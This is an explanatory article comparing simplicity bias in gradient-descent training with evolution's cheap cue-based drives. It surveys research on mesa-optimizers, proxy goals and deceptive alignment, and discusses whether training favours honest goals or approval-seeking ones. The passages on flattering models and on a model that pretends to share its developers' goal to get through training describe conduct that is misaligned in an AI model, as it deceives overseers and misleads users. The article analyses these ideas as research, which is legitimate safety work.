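# Simplicity bias in gradient descent and the comparison with evolution's cheap, cue-based drives

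## Cheap drives in evolution and simple solutions in training: the terms of the comparison

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a training method to settle on simple solutions when several solutions fit the training data equally well. In artificial intelligence, the term usually concerns neural networks trained by gradient descent. It matters to AI safety because developers judge a system in training mainly by its behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. An assistant that gives honest answers might aim at honesty or at the approval of the people who rate its answers. Simplicity bias raises the question of whether training favours the simplest of the goals that would have produced the same good behaviour.

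Gradient descent is usually compared with evolution. Natural selection favoured animals that left more descendants, but animals do not try to maximize that number. They have cue-based drives, which are motives that are triggered by easily sensed signals and that correlated with reproductive success in ancestral conditions. One explanation is that such drives were simple to encode. If gradient descent also favours solutions that are simple to encode, as Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019, a network may acquire a proxy goal, which correlates with the developers' intended goal in training but can fail to do so elsewhere.

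### Sweetness as a cheap drive

Among the foods available to early humans, sweet ones contained sugar, which supplied energy. To produce an animal that seeks sweet food, a genome needs only a short instruction for a taste receptor that responds to sugar and a connection from that receptor to the brain's reward system. An animal that aimed at fitness itself would need a model of genes and kinship, and a way to forecast how each action changes the number of gene copies in later generations. One explanation is that selection produced the taste for sweetness because the short instruction brought most of the benefit of aiming at fitness and took far less genetic information to encode. The drive remained when sugar became plentiful and eating more of it stopped being good for people.

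This is plausible, but other accounts fit the same facts. No ancestral animal had a concept of a gene, so a drive toward gene copies may have been impossible to evolve. The feedback was also sparse. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, the optimist points out that the only feedback in natural selection is which gene variants spread. The outcome therefore depends on accidents of the ancestral environment, and selection produces "whatever weird drives happened to be the easiest way" to succeed. "Easiest" here means more than having the shortest genetic instructions.

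### How training works

A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Ajeya Cotra describes how training sets them in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021). The parameters start at random values, so the network's first outputs are useless. The training program feeds in an example, scores the output, and changes every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. It repeats this millions or billions of times. The score is either a loss, which measures error and should go down, or a reward, which should go up. The procedure is called gradient descent because the gradient, a quantity from calculus, gives the direction in which a small change in the parameters reduces the error most. In practice, each step uses only a small random sample of the data, so the procedure is commonly called stochastic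 gradient descent, or SGD.

Developers train a language model in stages. Pretraining, the first and largest, teaches the network to predict text. Fine-tuning then shapes the model's behaviour, using either example answers or a reward, which often comes from human ratings. Developers who fine-tune with a reward often penalise the model for moving far from its pretrained behaviour.

None of this determines what a network will do with inputs unlike those in training. Many functions fit any finite set of examples but differ on other inputs. A training method's inductive bias is whatever makes it arrive at one of these functions rather than another. Simplicity bias is an inductive bias toward solutions that are simple by some stated measure, and much of the difficulty of the subject is in specifying that measure.

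### The colour and shape classifier

Cotra illustrated the point with an invented category, the "thneeb", whose pictured examples are all red and all the same shape. When asked to choose which is a thneeb, a red object of a new shape or a differently coloured object of the old shape, most people go by shape. A neural network, she wrote, would probably go by colour. As a partial explanation, she suggested that if SGD happens to find a colour detector first, that detector already classifies every training image correctly, so there is little pressure to find a shape detector. This is not a malfunction, because the training images don't show which property defines a thneeb.

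Hubinger retold the example with two classes in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* A network is trained to tell blue shapes of one form from red shapes of another, and the experimenter then swaps the colours. A network that learned colour will now give the opposite answers from one that learned shape, although both would have given the same answers during training. According to Hubinger, the network always learns colour.

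In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested which cues networks rely on when several work equally well. They trained networks on simple images of squares, ellipses and triangles in which colour, shape, scale and orientation all predicted the label perfectly, then tested them on images that broke the link between these cues. Across ten random starting points and three different network designs, the networks relied on colour far more than on the other cues, with accuracy near 100% when their answers were scored by colour. Two of the designs ignored the other cues, doing no better than a guess among three classes when scored by shape or scale. When the experimenters removed colour as a cue, the networks favoured scale.

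*Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) describes an image network whose similarity judgements depended clearly on shape and much more weakly on colour, so networks don't always favour colour. The training images and the network's design both affect which cue a network learns easily. The classifier example still shows that a network can meet its developers' standard perfectly by using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in training and fails when conditions change.

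### Four measures of simplicity

Hubinger explained the result by saying that the colour detector is simpler, that it is easier for gradient descent to implement, and that the inductive biases favour it. These are different claims, but people in the debate often treat them as one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith complains in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023) that talk of simplicity in this area is often too vague to assess. People use at least four different measures of simplicity.

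The measure of simplicity closest to the explanation that evolution favored drives that were easier to encode is description length, the number of bits needed to specify a solution in a given language. Its best-known form is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Hubinger uses a related measure, the length of the algorithm that a network's parameters implement when it is rewritten in a language such as Python. This length depends on the language chosen. Theorists usually ignore that dependence because a change of language adds at most a fixed number of bits, but Carlsmith doubts that anyone knows when that number is small enough to ignore in arguments about goals. Description length also depends on which concepts the system already has for other purposes, because a solution can refer to an existing concept, which may take very few bits.

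Smoothness is a property of the function a network computes, regardless of the length of the program for it. The output of a smooth function changes little when the input changes a little. Frequency is a related idea, and a low-frequency function varies slowly across its inputs. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) reports that networks often learn the low-frequency parts of a function before the high-frequency parts, and warns that the literature uses "several inequivalent notions of simplicity".

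A third approach measures how soon a network learns a feature. Availability is how readily a network picks up a feature from its input, as distinct from how well that feature predicts the answer. Cotra's suggestion about the colour detector fits this approach because it depends on which detector SGD finds first.

The last measure is based on the parameters themselves. A solution may count as simple because a network can implement it with parameters of small norm (small overall size), or because it fills a large volume of parameter space, so that many different settings produce it. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, connect volume with information: the larger the region of settings with low loss, the fewer bits it takes to specify that region. Carlsmith prefers a rougher measure, the number of parameters that a network uses to encode an algorithm. He suggests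 that training might favour algorithms that use fewer parameters because the network can use the spare ones to get more reward on other tasks.

Which measure of simplicity matters depends partly on how training unfolds. In Hubinger's account, if early steps largely determine the final network, speed of learning should matter a great deal. If training runs reach much the same solution whatever happens early on, description length or volume is the better guide. He leaned slightly toward the second possibility but considered both plausible.

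Measures of simplicity often agree. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses a toy world of four objects: a blue box, a blue circle, a red box and a red circle. Each object gets a two-digit binary label, so there are 256 possible assignments. In one orderly assignment, the first digit gives the colour and the second gives the shape; most other assignments have no such structure. A network trained from the same starting point on each assignment tends to learn the simpler ones faster. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that keeping a network's parameters small amounts to a strong preference for short programs.

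But a rule can be simple by description length and complicated by the standard of smoothness. For strings of ten bits, the rule MAJORITY outputs 1 if the string has more ones than zeros, and the rule PARITY outputs 1 if the number of ones is even. Each fits in one short sentence or one line of code, so both are simple by description length. Flipping a single bit always changes the output of PARITY. It can change the output of MAJORITY only when the string has five or six ones, so for 562 of the 1,024 strings no single flip makes any difference. Computer scientists call the number of single flips that change the output the sensitivity of the rule on that string. Sensitivity is always 10 for PARITY and averages about 2.5 for MAJORITY, so by the standard of smoothness PARITY is about as complicated as a rule can be.

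Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, learn MAJORITY reliably and fail on PARITY. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that a transformer computing PARITY needs larger parameters, or more extreme amplification inside its layers, as the strings get longer. They also showed that such a transformer sits at an isolated point in parameter space, where a tiny change to the parameters yields a different, much less sensitive function. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, showed that for long enough strings, the settings that compute PARITY have zero volume in parameter space, so a random starting point will almost surely miss them. They conjecture that the settings that compute MAJORITY have positive volume. PARITY is therefore complex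 by every measure except description length.

The difficulty of PARITY is also specific to transformers. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads its input one symbol at a time and carries a running state forward, fit PARITY easily because the state only has to switch between odd and even each time the network reads a 1. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) reports that randomly chosen parameters for one recurrent design produce PARITY over 60,000 times more often than a random draw from all possible rules would, so the volume of parameter space that a rule occupies depends on the architecture as well as the rule.

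Even volume does not always predict what is learned. A third rule, FIRST, copies the first bit of the string. Kövér and colleagues prove that it too has zero volume for long enough strings, and class it as unlearnable. Hahn and Rofin cite experiments in which transformers learn it well. Both can be right, because the proof concerns strings that grow without limit and experiments use strings of limited length. But applied to ordinary training, the theorem would give the wrong prediction for FIRST.

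Lau and colleagues built an extreme case on purpose. Their model has one parameter, *w*, between 0 and 1, and mixes two functions:

*f*(*x*, *w*) = *w*⁸ · *f*₁(*x*) + (1 − *w*⁸) · *f*₂(*x*)

Here *f*₁ is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a very short description, and *f*₂ is a random lookup table, which has a long one. At *w* = 0.5 the weight on the identity function is only 0.004, so half of all possible settings give the lookup table almost exactly. The lookup table is therefore simpler when measured by volume. Lau and colleagues concede that the example feels contrived, because the parameters of a real network act more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made functions. They think the volume measure might track something independent of the model in real networks, but they leave the question open.

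The colour experiment contains a milder disagreement, over the order of scale and shape. To estimate description length, Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest network that could memorize the labels for each cue. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even a network with 273,000 parameters could not memorize the labels for orientation. They also measured how far they could push the parameters away from a solution before retraining led to a different cue. Colour again came first and orientation last, but shape now ranked above scale. Where their networks' preferences were mixed enough to show an order, that order matched the parameter counts.

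Calling a solution simple because training favours it would remove every disagreement. Carlsmith labels this "trivial simplicity". Lau and colleagues similarly warn that, under their own measure, a bias toward large volumes cannot by itself explain why networks find simple functions, because the measure's definition of simplicity makes the explanation circular. The claim that training selects the simplest goal has content only if someone can measure simplicity before seeing which goal training selected.

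### Mapping evolution onto training

The comparison pairs four features of evolution with four features of training.

| Evolution | Training | An important difference |
|---|---|---|
| Genome | Parameters | A genome guides the growth of a brain that then learns; the parameters are the network's final settings |
| Mutation and selection | Gradient updates | Mutations are random; a gradient gives a direction for every parameter at once |
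| Fitness | Loss or reward | Selection registers only reproductive success; developers can score each output |
| Cue-based drive | Learned goal | Drives are familiar from behaviour; whether a network has a goal is often in dispute |

Some critics reject the pairing of genome with parameters. Quintin Pope, in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, compares evolution to a search over architectures, the designs within which learning takes place, and compares training to what a brain learns within one lifetime. The taste for sweetness would then resemble a reward that a designer builds into the learning process, and a network's goals would correspond to the goals that people acquire under the influence of that reward. Training also has developers, whose intended goal can differ from the reward, while natural selection has no intended goal. A network can depart from its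 developers' intention by pursuing a proxy for the reward, or by pursuing the reward itself if it was badly chosen.

Even if we accept the pairing, the argument from cheap drives to cheap goals needs evidence for two steps. The first is from what is easy to encode in a genome to what is easy to learn by gradient descent. The explanation of our taste for sweetness depends on the length of a genetic instruction, but gradient descent works on parameters, where the speed of learning a solution and the volume of parameter space it occupies may matter more. PARITY has a short description, yet transformers fail to learn it, so a short description alone does not make a goal easy for training to reach.

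The comparison also involves a step from features to goals. A classifier that relies on colour labels images but does not pursue anything. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* tests the same contrast between colour and shape in agents that move toward objects. It retrained one agent 100 times, changing only the random seed, and then offered each copy a choice between a yellow gem, which shared the training target's colour, and a line, which shared its shape. When the line was red, most of the agents chose the gem. When it was green, many of the same agents chose the line, and when it was blue, they all chose the gem again. Neither "colour" nor "shape" is a good description of the goal of an agent whose choice changes with the colour of the line.

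## The view that training, like evolution, settles on cheap proxies

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave the fullest early statement of the comparison between evolution and training in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They wrote it three years before the release of ChatGPT and relied on arguments and imagined examples rather than experiments. They call the work speculative and leave open whether advanced systems will have goals of their own. If a network does acquire a goal, they argue, that goal might have a shorter description than the objective that training scores the network on, take less computation to pursue, or be reached earlier in training. Different arguments in the paper rely on different advantages.

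### What it takes for a network to have a goal

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did all the searching. Image classifiers are generally not optimizers either.

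Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through settings of a network's parameters. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer, and they call the loss or reward it improves the base objective. If the trained network runs its own search, it is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective of that search is its mesa-objective. In the comparison with evolution, natural selection is the base optimizer, fitness is the base objective, and the human brain is a mesa-optimizer. A plant is not a mesa-optimizer, because it only carries out fixed responses that selection has tuned.

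A toy model shows why training might produce a mesa-optimizer. Suppose an environment contains *N* situations that each require a different policy. Training can supply *P* bits of optimization, where one bit cuts the set of candidate policies in half. If the network does *x* bits of searching for itself in each situation, and it costs training *f*(*x*) bits to build a network that can do so, the total for each situation is

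(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

Training has to divide its remaining effort among all *N* situations, but the network can apply its whole search to whichever situation it is in. Adding one more bit of search therefore helps as long as it takes fewer than *N* bits of training effort, so search has a greater advantage in more varied environments. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes many questionable assumptions.

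A general method for solving mazes has a shorter description than a list of every turn through a long maze. A training method that strongly favoured short programs might therefore produce a general maze-solver even if it trained on only one maze.

A mesa-optimizer is pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not in all other conditions. If the two agree everywhere, it is robustly aligned. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching the door of a maze. All the doors in training are red, so the agent might learn the objective of reaching something red. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects, it would then navigate skilfully to a red object instead of the door.

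Both terms compare the network's objective with the reward, which may itself be a poor measure of the intended goal. Hubinger and colleagues call the match between the network's objective and the reward inner alignment, and the match between the reward and the developers' intention outer alignment. Their arguments about proxies concern inner alignment.

### Proxies may have shorter descriptions

The argument most similar to the evolutionary explanation of our taste for sweetness is about description length. Only a few objectives agree with the base objective everywhere, but many agree with it on the training data alone, so this larger group is more likely to contain an unusually short objective. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect that several pseudo-aligned networks will usually be simpler than any robustly aligned one.

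If objectives had random lengths and there were 99 proxies for one faithful objective, the faithful one would be the shortest only one time in a hundred. But many proxies are longer than the faithful objective because they add an exception to it, such as "reach a door, unless the door is green". The argument depends on proxies that fit the training data and are also short, such as "reach something red". Whether one exists depends on the task, and a base objective that is already very short leaves little room for a shorter proxy.

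A complex base objective can have many shorter rivals. If it takes *n* bits to specify, there are almost 2ⁿ shorter bit strings, about a million when *n* is 20 and a billion when *n* is 30. Developers could try to add training situations in which each shorter rival gives the wrong answer, but Hubinger and colleagues conclude that ruling out every one becomes exponentially harder as the base objective gets more complex. This may overstate the difficulty, because one situation can expose many rivals at once. If each new situation eliminated half of the remaining rivals, 20 situations would eliminate about a million.

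### Proxies may take less computation to pursue

Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To see why it should avoid stubbing its toe, the child would have to work out that the injury slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain can avoid the injury without this reasoning.

They describe the dislike of pain as a form of pre-computation. Over many generations, selection in effect computed that pain goes with lower fitness and stored the result as a motive. Similarly, a network with a proxy goal doesn't have to infer what leads to reward, so it can use its computation to make better plans. This helps only if the link between the proxy and the base objective stays fairly stable in training. A proxy should reduce the computation needed by more in complex environments, which also supply more possible proxies.

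This argument is about running time, and penalizing running time can have a different effect from penalizing description length. Searching takes time, so a penalty on slow computation discourages training from producing a mesa-optimizer at all, whereas a penalty on description length encourages search, as in the maze example. But if training produces a mesa-optimizer anyway, the penalty on slow computation favours a proxy goal over one that matches the training objective.

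The argument has a gap. Pressure to save time makes a system likely to store pre-computed shortcuts, but it can store them as beliefs instead of goals. A chess player who wants only to win can rely on the rule that a queen is worth about nine pawns without valuing queens for their own sake. Similarly, a child who cared only about its genes could be born believing that pain is bad for reproduction. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that training could put information about the base objective into a network's expectations about its tasks and leave its goal unchanged.

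### Proxies may form earlier

Gradient descent adjusts each parameter in the direction that would reduce the loss, given the current values of all the others. A component that is useful only in combination with parts the network lacks doesn't reduce the loss yet, so training doesn't favor it. Components that depend on few others should therefore tend to develop first.

Suppose a cleaning robot is rewarded for a clean room, and the proxy is the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. To pursue the proxy, the robot needs a model of how its actions move dust into the vacuum cleaner. To pursue a clean room through the same actions, it also needs a model of how collecting dust makes the room clean, which is useless until the first model works. Hubinger and colleagues infer that mesa-optimizers might begin with proxy goals and perhaps become more faithful to the rewarded goal later. They call this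 argument informal, and it holds only if the network's computation divides neatly into separate models like these.

This argument depends on the order of learning. It would apply even if the faithful goal had the shorter description, because that goal could still need more working parts before it brought any benefit. The argument does not settle whether the proxy lasts. If a robot vacuumed the soil out of a potted plant during training, it would lose reward, and training would then push against the proxy. If that never happened in training, the proxy would earn full reward and leave no error to correct, as in Cotra's colour detector example.

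### The button and the lamp

Two goals can also produce identical behaviour throughout training. In Hubinger and colleagues' example, the reward depends on a lamp. Pressing a button always turns the lamp on ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. An agent that wants to press the button and one that wants the lamp lit will both press the button as often as they can.

The training environment does contain the information needed to tell these goals apart. The reward comes after the ten-second delay, so its source must be the lamp. But training scores what the agent does, and both agents do the same thing. Hubinger and colleagues write the relationship in two lines:

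*θ*\* = arg max over *θ* of E[*O*(base)(*π*(*θ*))]

*π*(*θ*) = arg max over *π* of E[*O*(mesa)(*π* | *θ*)]

Here *θ* stands for the network's parameters, *π* for a policy, *O* for an objective and E for an average over training situations. In the first line, training selects the parameters by how well the resulting policy scores on the base objective. In the second, the network selects that policy by its own objective, the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective affects the first line only through the policy, so training cannot distinguish between two objectives that lead to the same policy.

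Hubinger and colleagues call this problem unidentifiability. It can arise even if wanting the lamp lit is just as simple, quick and easy to learn as wanting to press the button. Developers could distinguish the two goals by disconnecting the button in some training episodes and giving the agent another way to light the lamp.

### DNA and the missing concept of fitness

Hubinger and colleagues present evolution as an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. They do not expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny, and they point out an important difference. Evolution specifies a brain indirectly, through what they call the information funnel of DNA, which creates pressure to compress the brain's design. Gradient descent sets a network's parameters directly, so ordinary training has no such funnel. A funnel could appear if developers trained a system to design many other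 networks, because the system would need a single compact method for all of them.

Early humans could not have learned from anything they saw or heard that DNA existed, or how their actions affected their genetic fitness. To make them care about fitness, evolution would have had to build a model of genes into the brain at birth, which would have needed a long description. A drive based on food or pain can have a short description because both relate directly to the senses. Eliezer Yudkowsky likewise noted in an earlier essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century.

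The missing concept is only part of the explanation. Our ancestors knew about children and grandchildren, and a single overriding desire for many grandchildren would have tracked fitness more closely than a mixture of hunger, curiosity and concern for status. Evolution did not make that desire our main motive, so having a concept isn't enough to make it the goal. As in the argument about the toe, the reason may be that planning for grandchildren takes far more computation than responding to hunger.

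A language model is in a very different position from an early human if its training text discusses honesty, helpfulness and what people want. Hubinger and colleagues say that a faithful goal needs an especially long description when the network's input contains no easily inferred information about the base objective. Text about the intended goal makes much of that description unnecessary. The model may need a concept of honesty to predict the text anyway, and its goal could then refer to that concept without describing it again.

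The compression argument now only compares goals that have all become shorter to describe. The same text also discusses approval, flattery and passing tests. If a model has concepts of both honesty and approval, the remaining difference in description length might be small and could favour either one. Hubinger and colleagues expected the proxy to be shorter because proxies are more numerous, which is weak evidence about any particular pair of concepts.

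Knowing about a goal also differs from having it. In the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that we shouldn't expect an AI that learns to act like any of us on request to become much like a human (*Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*). Elsewhere they observe that a system can predict what drunk people will say without being drunk. Similarly, a model's knowledge of kindness doesn't imply that it is kind, but this doesn't show that giving a model with that knowledge the goal of kindness would require much added complexity.

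### Squirrels and taste buds

Yudkowsky and Soares's own version of the argument gives more weight to what evolution could reach early. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another part of the supplement, compares an ordinary squirrel with an imaginary one that stores nuts as part of a plan to pass on its genes. The planner would need to understand winter, eating and mating, and how they connect. Squirrels had to survive winters before any of them had such a brain, so selection favoured an instinct to hoard. The supplement also mentions studies in which beavers plugged holes when they heard running water but ignored visible leaks that experimenters had silenced. The sound is the beaver's cue, and responding to it was useful because it kept water behind the dam.

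Yudkowsky and Soares explain the appeal of junk food in the same way. They argue that it was easier for evolution to connect the taste of sugar to the existing reward system than to build in a concept of nutrition and link it to appetite, in the sense that the connection required little new machinery and brought an immediate benefit. They expect gradient descent likewise to build whatever mechanism most easily produces an immediate improvement.

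A drive that was easy to acquire can still end up complex. In an earlier post, *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares described human taste in food as a huge and complex set of preferences, in which ice cream is good frozen but not melted. That complexity is hard to reconcile with the claim that evolution selected the shortest goal. It fits better with the view that evolution made many small additions, each easy to make given what was already there.

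In the supplement's example from current AI, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that language models have acquired something like a basic impulse to flatter users, comparable to the squirrel's impulse to hoard. But they also say that training often rewarded models for flattery. To that extent, a flattering model is doing what it was rewarded for, and the problem is that the reward didn't match the intended goal. Hubinger and colleagues call this an outer alignment failure, and it gives no evidence that training tends to produce simple goals instead of the one it rewards.

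### How far the genome makes evolution different

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that natural selection favours simple solutions "much more sharply" than gradient descent does. The human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases, or roughly 750 megabytes, and much of it is repetitive. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, more than a thousand times as much as the genome.

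They use this difference to explain why humans ended up with some motives worth having. Early humans benefited from looking like good friends, and genes that made them real friends were a simple way to achieve that. The genome was too small to encode a complete guide to lying, and people needed to look honest before they were clever enough to know when a lie was safe. Empathy may have a related origin. *Human Values Are Contingent* suggests that our ancestors predicted other people by using their own brains as a template, which worked because the brains were alike. A network trained by gradient descent can store vast numbers of conversational patterns, so it can appear friendly without relying on such a simple solution.

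Hubinger and colleagues see pressure for short descriptions as a reason to expect goals that depart from the base objective. Friendship is such a departure, since evolution's base objective was fitness, but people are glad to have it. Yudkowsky and Soares think the danger is partly that gradient descent prefers simplicity too weakly to produce something like friendship again. Both positions can be right, because a simple proxy may be good or bad by human standards. But if gradient descent's preference for simplicity is much weaker than evolution's, the human taste for sugar is also weaker evidence about what goals networks will develop.

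Yudkowsky and Soares can accept this and still keep their conclusion. They treat squirrel-like drives as one way training might go wrong, and they expect complications from any method that grows an AI that its developers don't understand.

### Cheap goals and undetermined goals

In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares separate the argument about simple, cue-based drives from an argument about ambiguous data. They write that even if gradient descent could produce only coherent planners with no shallow instincts, the training data would not clearly distinguish helping people from getting people to say they were helped. This is the problem of the button and the lamp. It leaves more than one goal consistent with training, and they use the argument about simple drives to predict which of those goals training will produce.

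Only the claim that the proxies will be simple depends on simplicity bias. The lamp example would still hold if measurements showed that gradient descent had no bias toward simple goals. A strong bias could even make ambiguous data harmless, if the intended goal were the simplest one that fit the data.

In Zack Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, the pessimist, Doomimir, considers programs that do modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Doomimir guesses that the shortest program that is correct for all inputs up to a googol (1 followed by 100 zeros) would also be correct for larger inputs, even though countless other programs are right up to a googol and wrong beyond it. The existence of many bad solutions therefore doesn't show that training will find one.

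Doomimir bases his case on natural selection, which optimized for fitness. The first solution it found worked in the ancestral environment but stopped maximizing fitness in the modern one. He calls this our only example of an outer optimization process producing general intelligence. The example is enough to refute the assumption that a trained system always adopts its training objective, an assumption that Simplicia, the optimist, agrees is foolish.

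She disputes how much else follows. She says developers can supply billions of examples of the outputs they want, so far fewer solutions fit than under evolution's sparse feedback. She also questions whether human drives missed their target. Evolution could be described as selecting people for mating, hunting, finding allies and avoiding disease, in which case they came to want much of what they were selected for.

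The characters also argue about selective breeding. *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, likewise holds that training a model for a particular task resembles selective breeding more than natural selection. Simplicia mentions loyal dogs and meaty livestock. Doomimir answers that when breeders selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop, they got aggressive birds that made their neighbours lay less. Simplicia replies that bullying may have been the simplest change that let a hen lay more eggs than the others. That supports the view that selection settles on simple solutions, but it also suggests that breeders could have foreseen the problem by thinking harder about what they were rewarding.

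Doomimir's last argument is that if human survival requires getting 100 bits of an AI's goals right, training must find one possibility in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. He thinks humanlike behaviour in present systems might account for a few of those bits at most. But a system that already has the concepts involved could need far fewer bits.

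## The view that pretraining makes the intended goal cheap

If a language model has already learned a concept of honesty from predicting text, fine-tuning could produce the goal of being honest by connecting that concept to the model's decisions. Fine-tuning would then have to learn only the connection, however complicated honesty is, so the intended goal might be as easy to learn as any proxy.

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose defended a version of this view in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, where they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Their critics mostly accept that language models learn human concepts but dispute whether training will connect the right concept to the model's decisions.

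### A goal as a reference to a concept

Robert Kirk stated the argument briefly in a comment under *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. In the talk, Hubinger had divided a model's complexity into three parts:

complexity of the model = world model + optimization process + goal

The world model is what the network has learned about how things work, and the optimization process is its search for good actions. Hubinger argued that, of the three parts, the goal would differ most in complexity between aligned and misaligned models. Kirk replied that all three would use the same internal concepts. The goal would be one of these concepts, or a weighted mix of several, and therefore "very simple to specify". It would not need its own copy of the machinery that recognizes honesty in text.

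In the notation of Kolmogorov complexity, this replaces K(goal), the description length of the goal on its own, with K(goal | world model), its description length given the world model as input. K(goal | world model) can be very small even when K(goal) is very large.

Kirk compared a sincere model with one that only pretends to share its developers' goal to get through training. The pretender also needs a concept of what training rewards, because it has to know what to imitate. A sincere model could aim at the same concept directly, so Kirk expected the two to be about equally complex. This removes an advantage in simplicity that Hubinger had attributed to the pretender, without giving one to the sincere model. The concept is also of the training objective, so if that objective was badly chosen, a model that sincerely pursued it would still not have the intended goal.

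### The cost of picking one concept in a million

Suppose a pretrained model has a million concepts and can refer to each of them equally easily. Picking one takes about 20 bits (log₂ 1,000,000), because 20 yes-or-no questions can separate about a million possibilities. This number doesn't depend on how complex the concept is. Even if a full description of human values took up a gigabyte, or 8 billion bits, a model that had learned those values during pretraining would need only about 20 bits to refer to them.

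Fine-tuning could easily supply 20 bits of information. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries at most one bit, so 20 perfectly chosen ratings would be enough in principle. Twenty bits is far less than the 100 that Doomimir supposed training might have to get right.

But suppose that a thousand of the million concepts fit the training data equally well. Besides honesty, these might include sounding honest, agreeing with what the rater already believes, and avoiding claims that the rater can check. Narrowing a million concepts to a thousand accounts for about 10 of the 20 bits. The other 10 have to come from examples in which the remaining concepts lead to different behaviour, such as a question on which the rater holds a false belief but still gives the correct answer the higher rating. Even ten million examples in which these concepts all lead to the same behaviour would supply none of the missing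 bits.

Without such examples, the outcome depends on the training method's inductive bias. A preference for short descriptions doesn't favor the intended concept if all thousand references have the same length. A random choice among them would select the intended concept one time in a thousand.

The references might also differ in length. An efficient code gives its shortest names to the items it uses most, and an item that comes up with probability *p* gets a name of about −log₂ *p* bits. If a model used the concept of what a person will approve of eight times as often as the concept of what is true, its reference to approval would be 3 bits shorter. A training method that halved a goal's odds for every extra bit would then favour approval by 8 to 1. These odds would be reversed if the model used the concept of truth eight times as often. This line of reasoning, which might be called the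 pointer argument, implies that both goals take few bits to specify, but it doesn't establish which takes fewer.

These calculations also treat learning a goal as picking an entry from a numbered list, but gradient descent strengthens or weakens existing connections in the network. A concept with a short reference could therefore still be slow to gain influence over behaviour. Experiments on pretrained models can test whether concepts learned in pretraining become easier to use.

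### What evolution had no way to refer to

Pope argues that evolution is a poor guide to training because our ancestors had no concept of fitness for evolution to connect to their motives, whereas language models' training text does contain human values.

He adds that selection had no direct control over what people came to value. He compares this to trying to land a plane at a particular airport by choosing only the shape of its fuselage before take-off, without knowing where the airport is.

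This may also help explain why selection did not make a desire for grandchildren our ancestors' main motive, even though they had the concept. A genome is fixed before a child learns anything and has no simple way to pick out a concept that the child's brain will form years later. But gradient descent can act on a concept after the network has formed it.

Pope also argues that training makes some goals much easier to instil than others, and he expects a goal to be easier to instil when more data demonstrate it. Yudkowsky has used the example of asking an AI to make a cell-for-cell copy of a strawberry without destroying the world. The request is short, but Pope points out that there are roughly no examples of anyone carrying it out, while there are a great many of people acting on ordinary human values. By this standard, "simple" means common in the data, so a goal that takes one sentence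 to state can still be hard to train. But human text also contains plenty of flattery and deceit, so the same standard would make some bad goals easy to instil too.

Pope and Belrose argue that human values must be fairly simple because almost everyone in a society shares them and children learn them within a few years. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, answers that a simple solution doesn't help developers who don't know what it is. Byrnes, who studies the innate drives behind human behaviour, guesses that describing those related to compassion would take hundreds of lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), and says nobody knows what those lines are.

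Byrnes also doesn't think that training on human ratings would recover these innate drives, because the reward in such training approximates the preferences of adults. He suspects that the innate drive behind laughter involves hormone levels and poorly understood signals in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain. That drive is very different from an adult's sense of humour, so ratings of jokes would teach a model about adult humour but almost nothing about the drive.

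This is a good objection to inferring that alignment is easy because drives are simple. It is weaker against the pointer argument, which depends only on a concept of kindness learned from adults' writing. Byrnes says he might agree that such a reward captures adult preferences well, but he wants the optimists to defend that claim separately.

### Whether the model has the same concept as its developers

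A short reference helps only if the model has a concept that matches what its developers mean. If its closest concept to honesty covered every literally true statement, including ones chosen to mislead, the reference would need extra bits to exclude the misleading ones.

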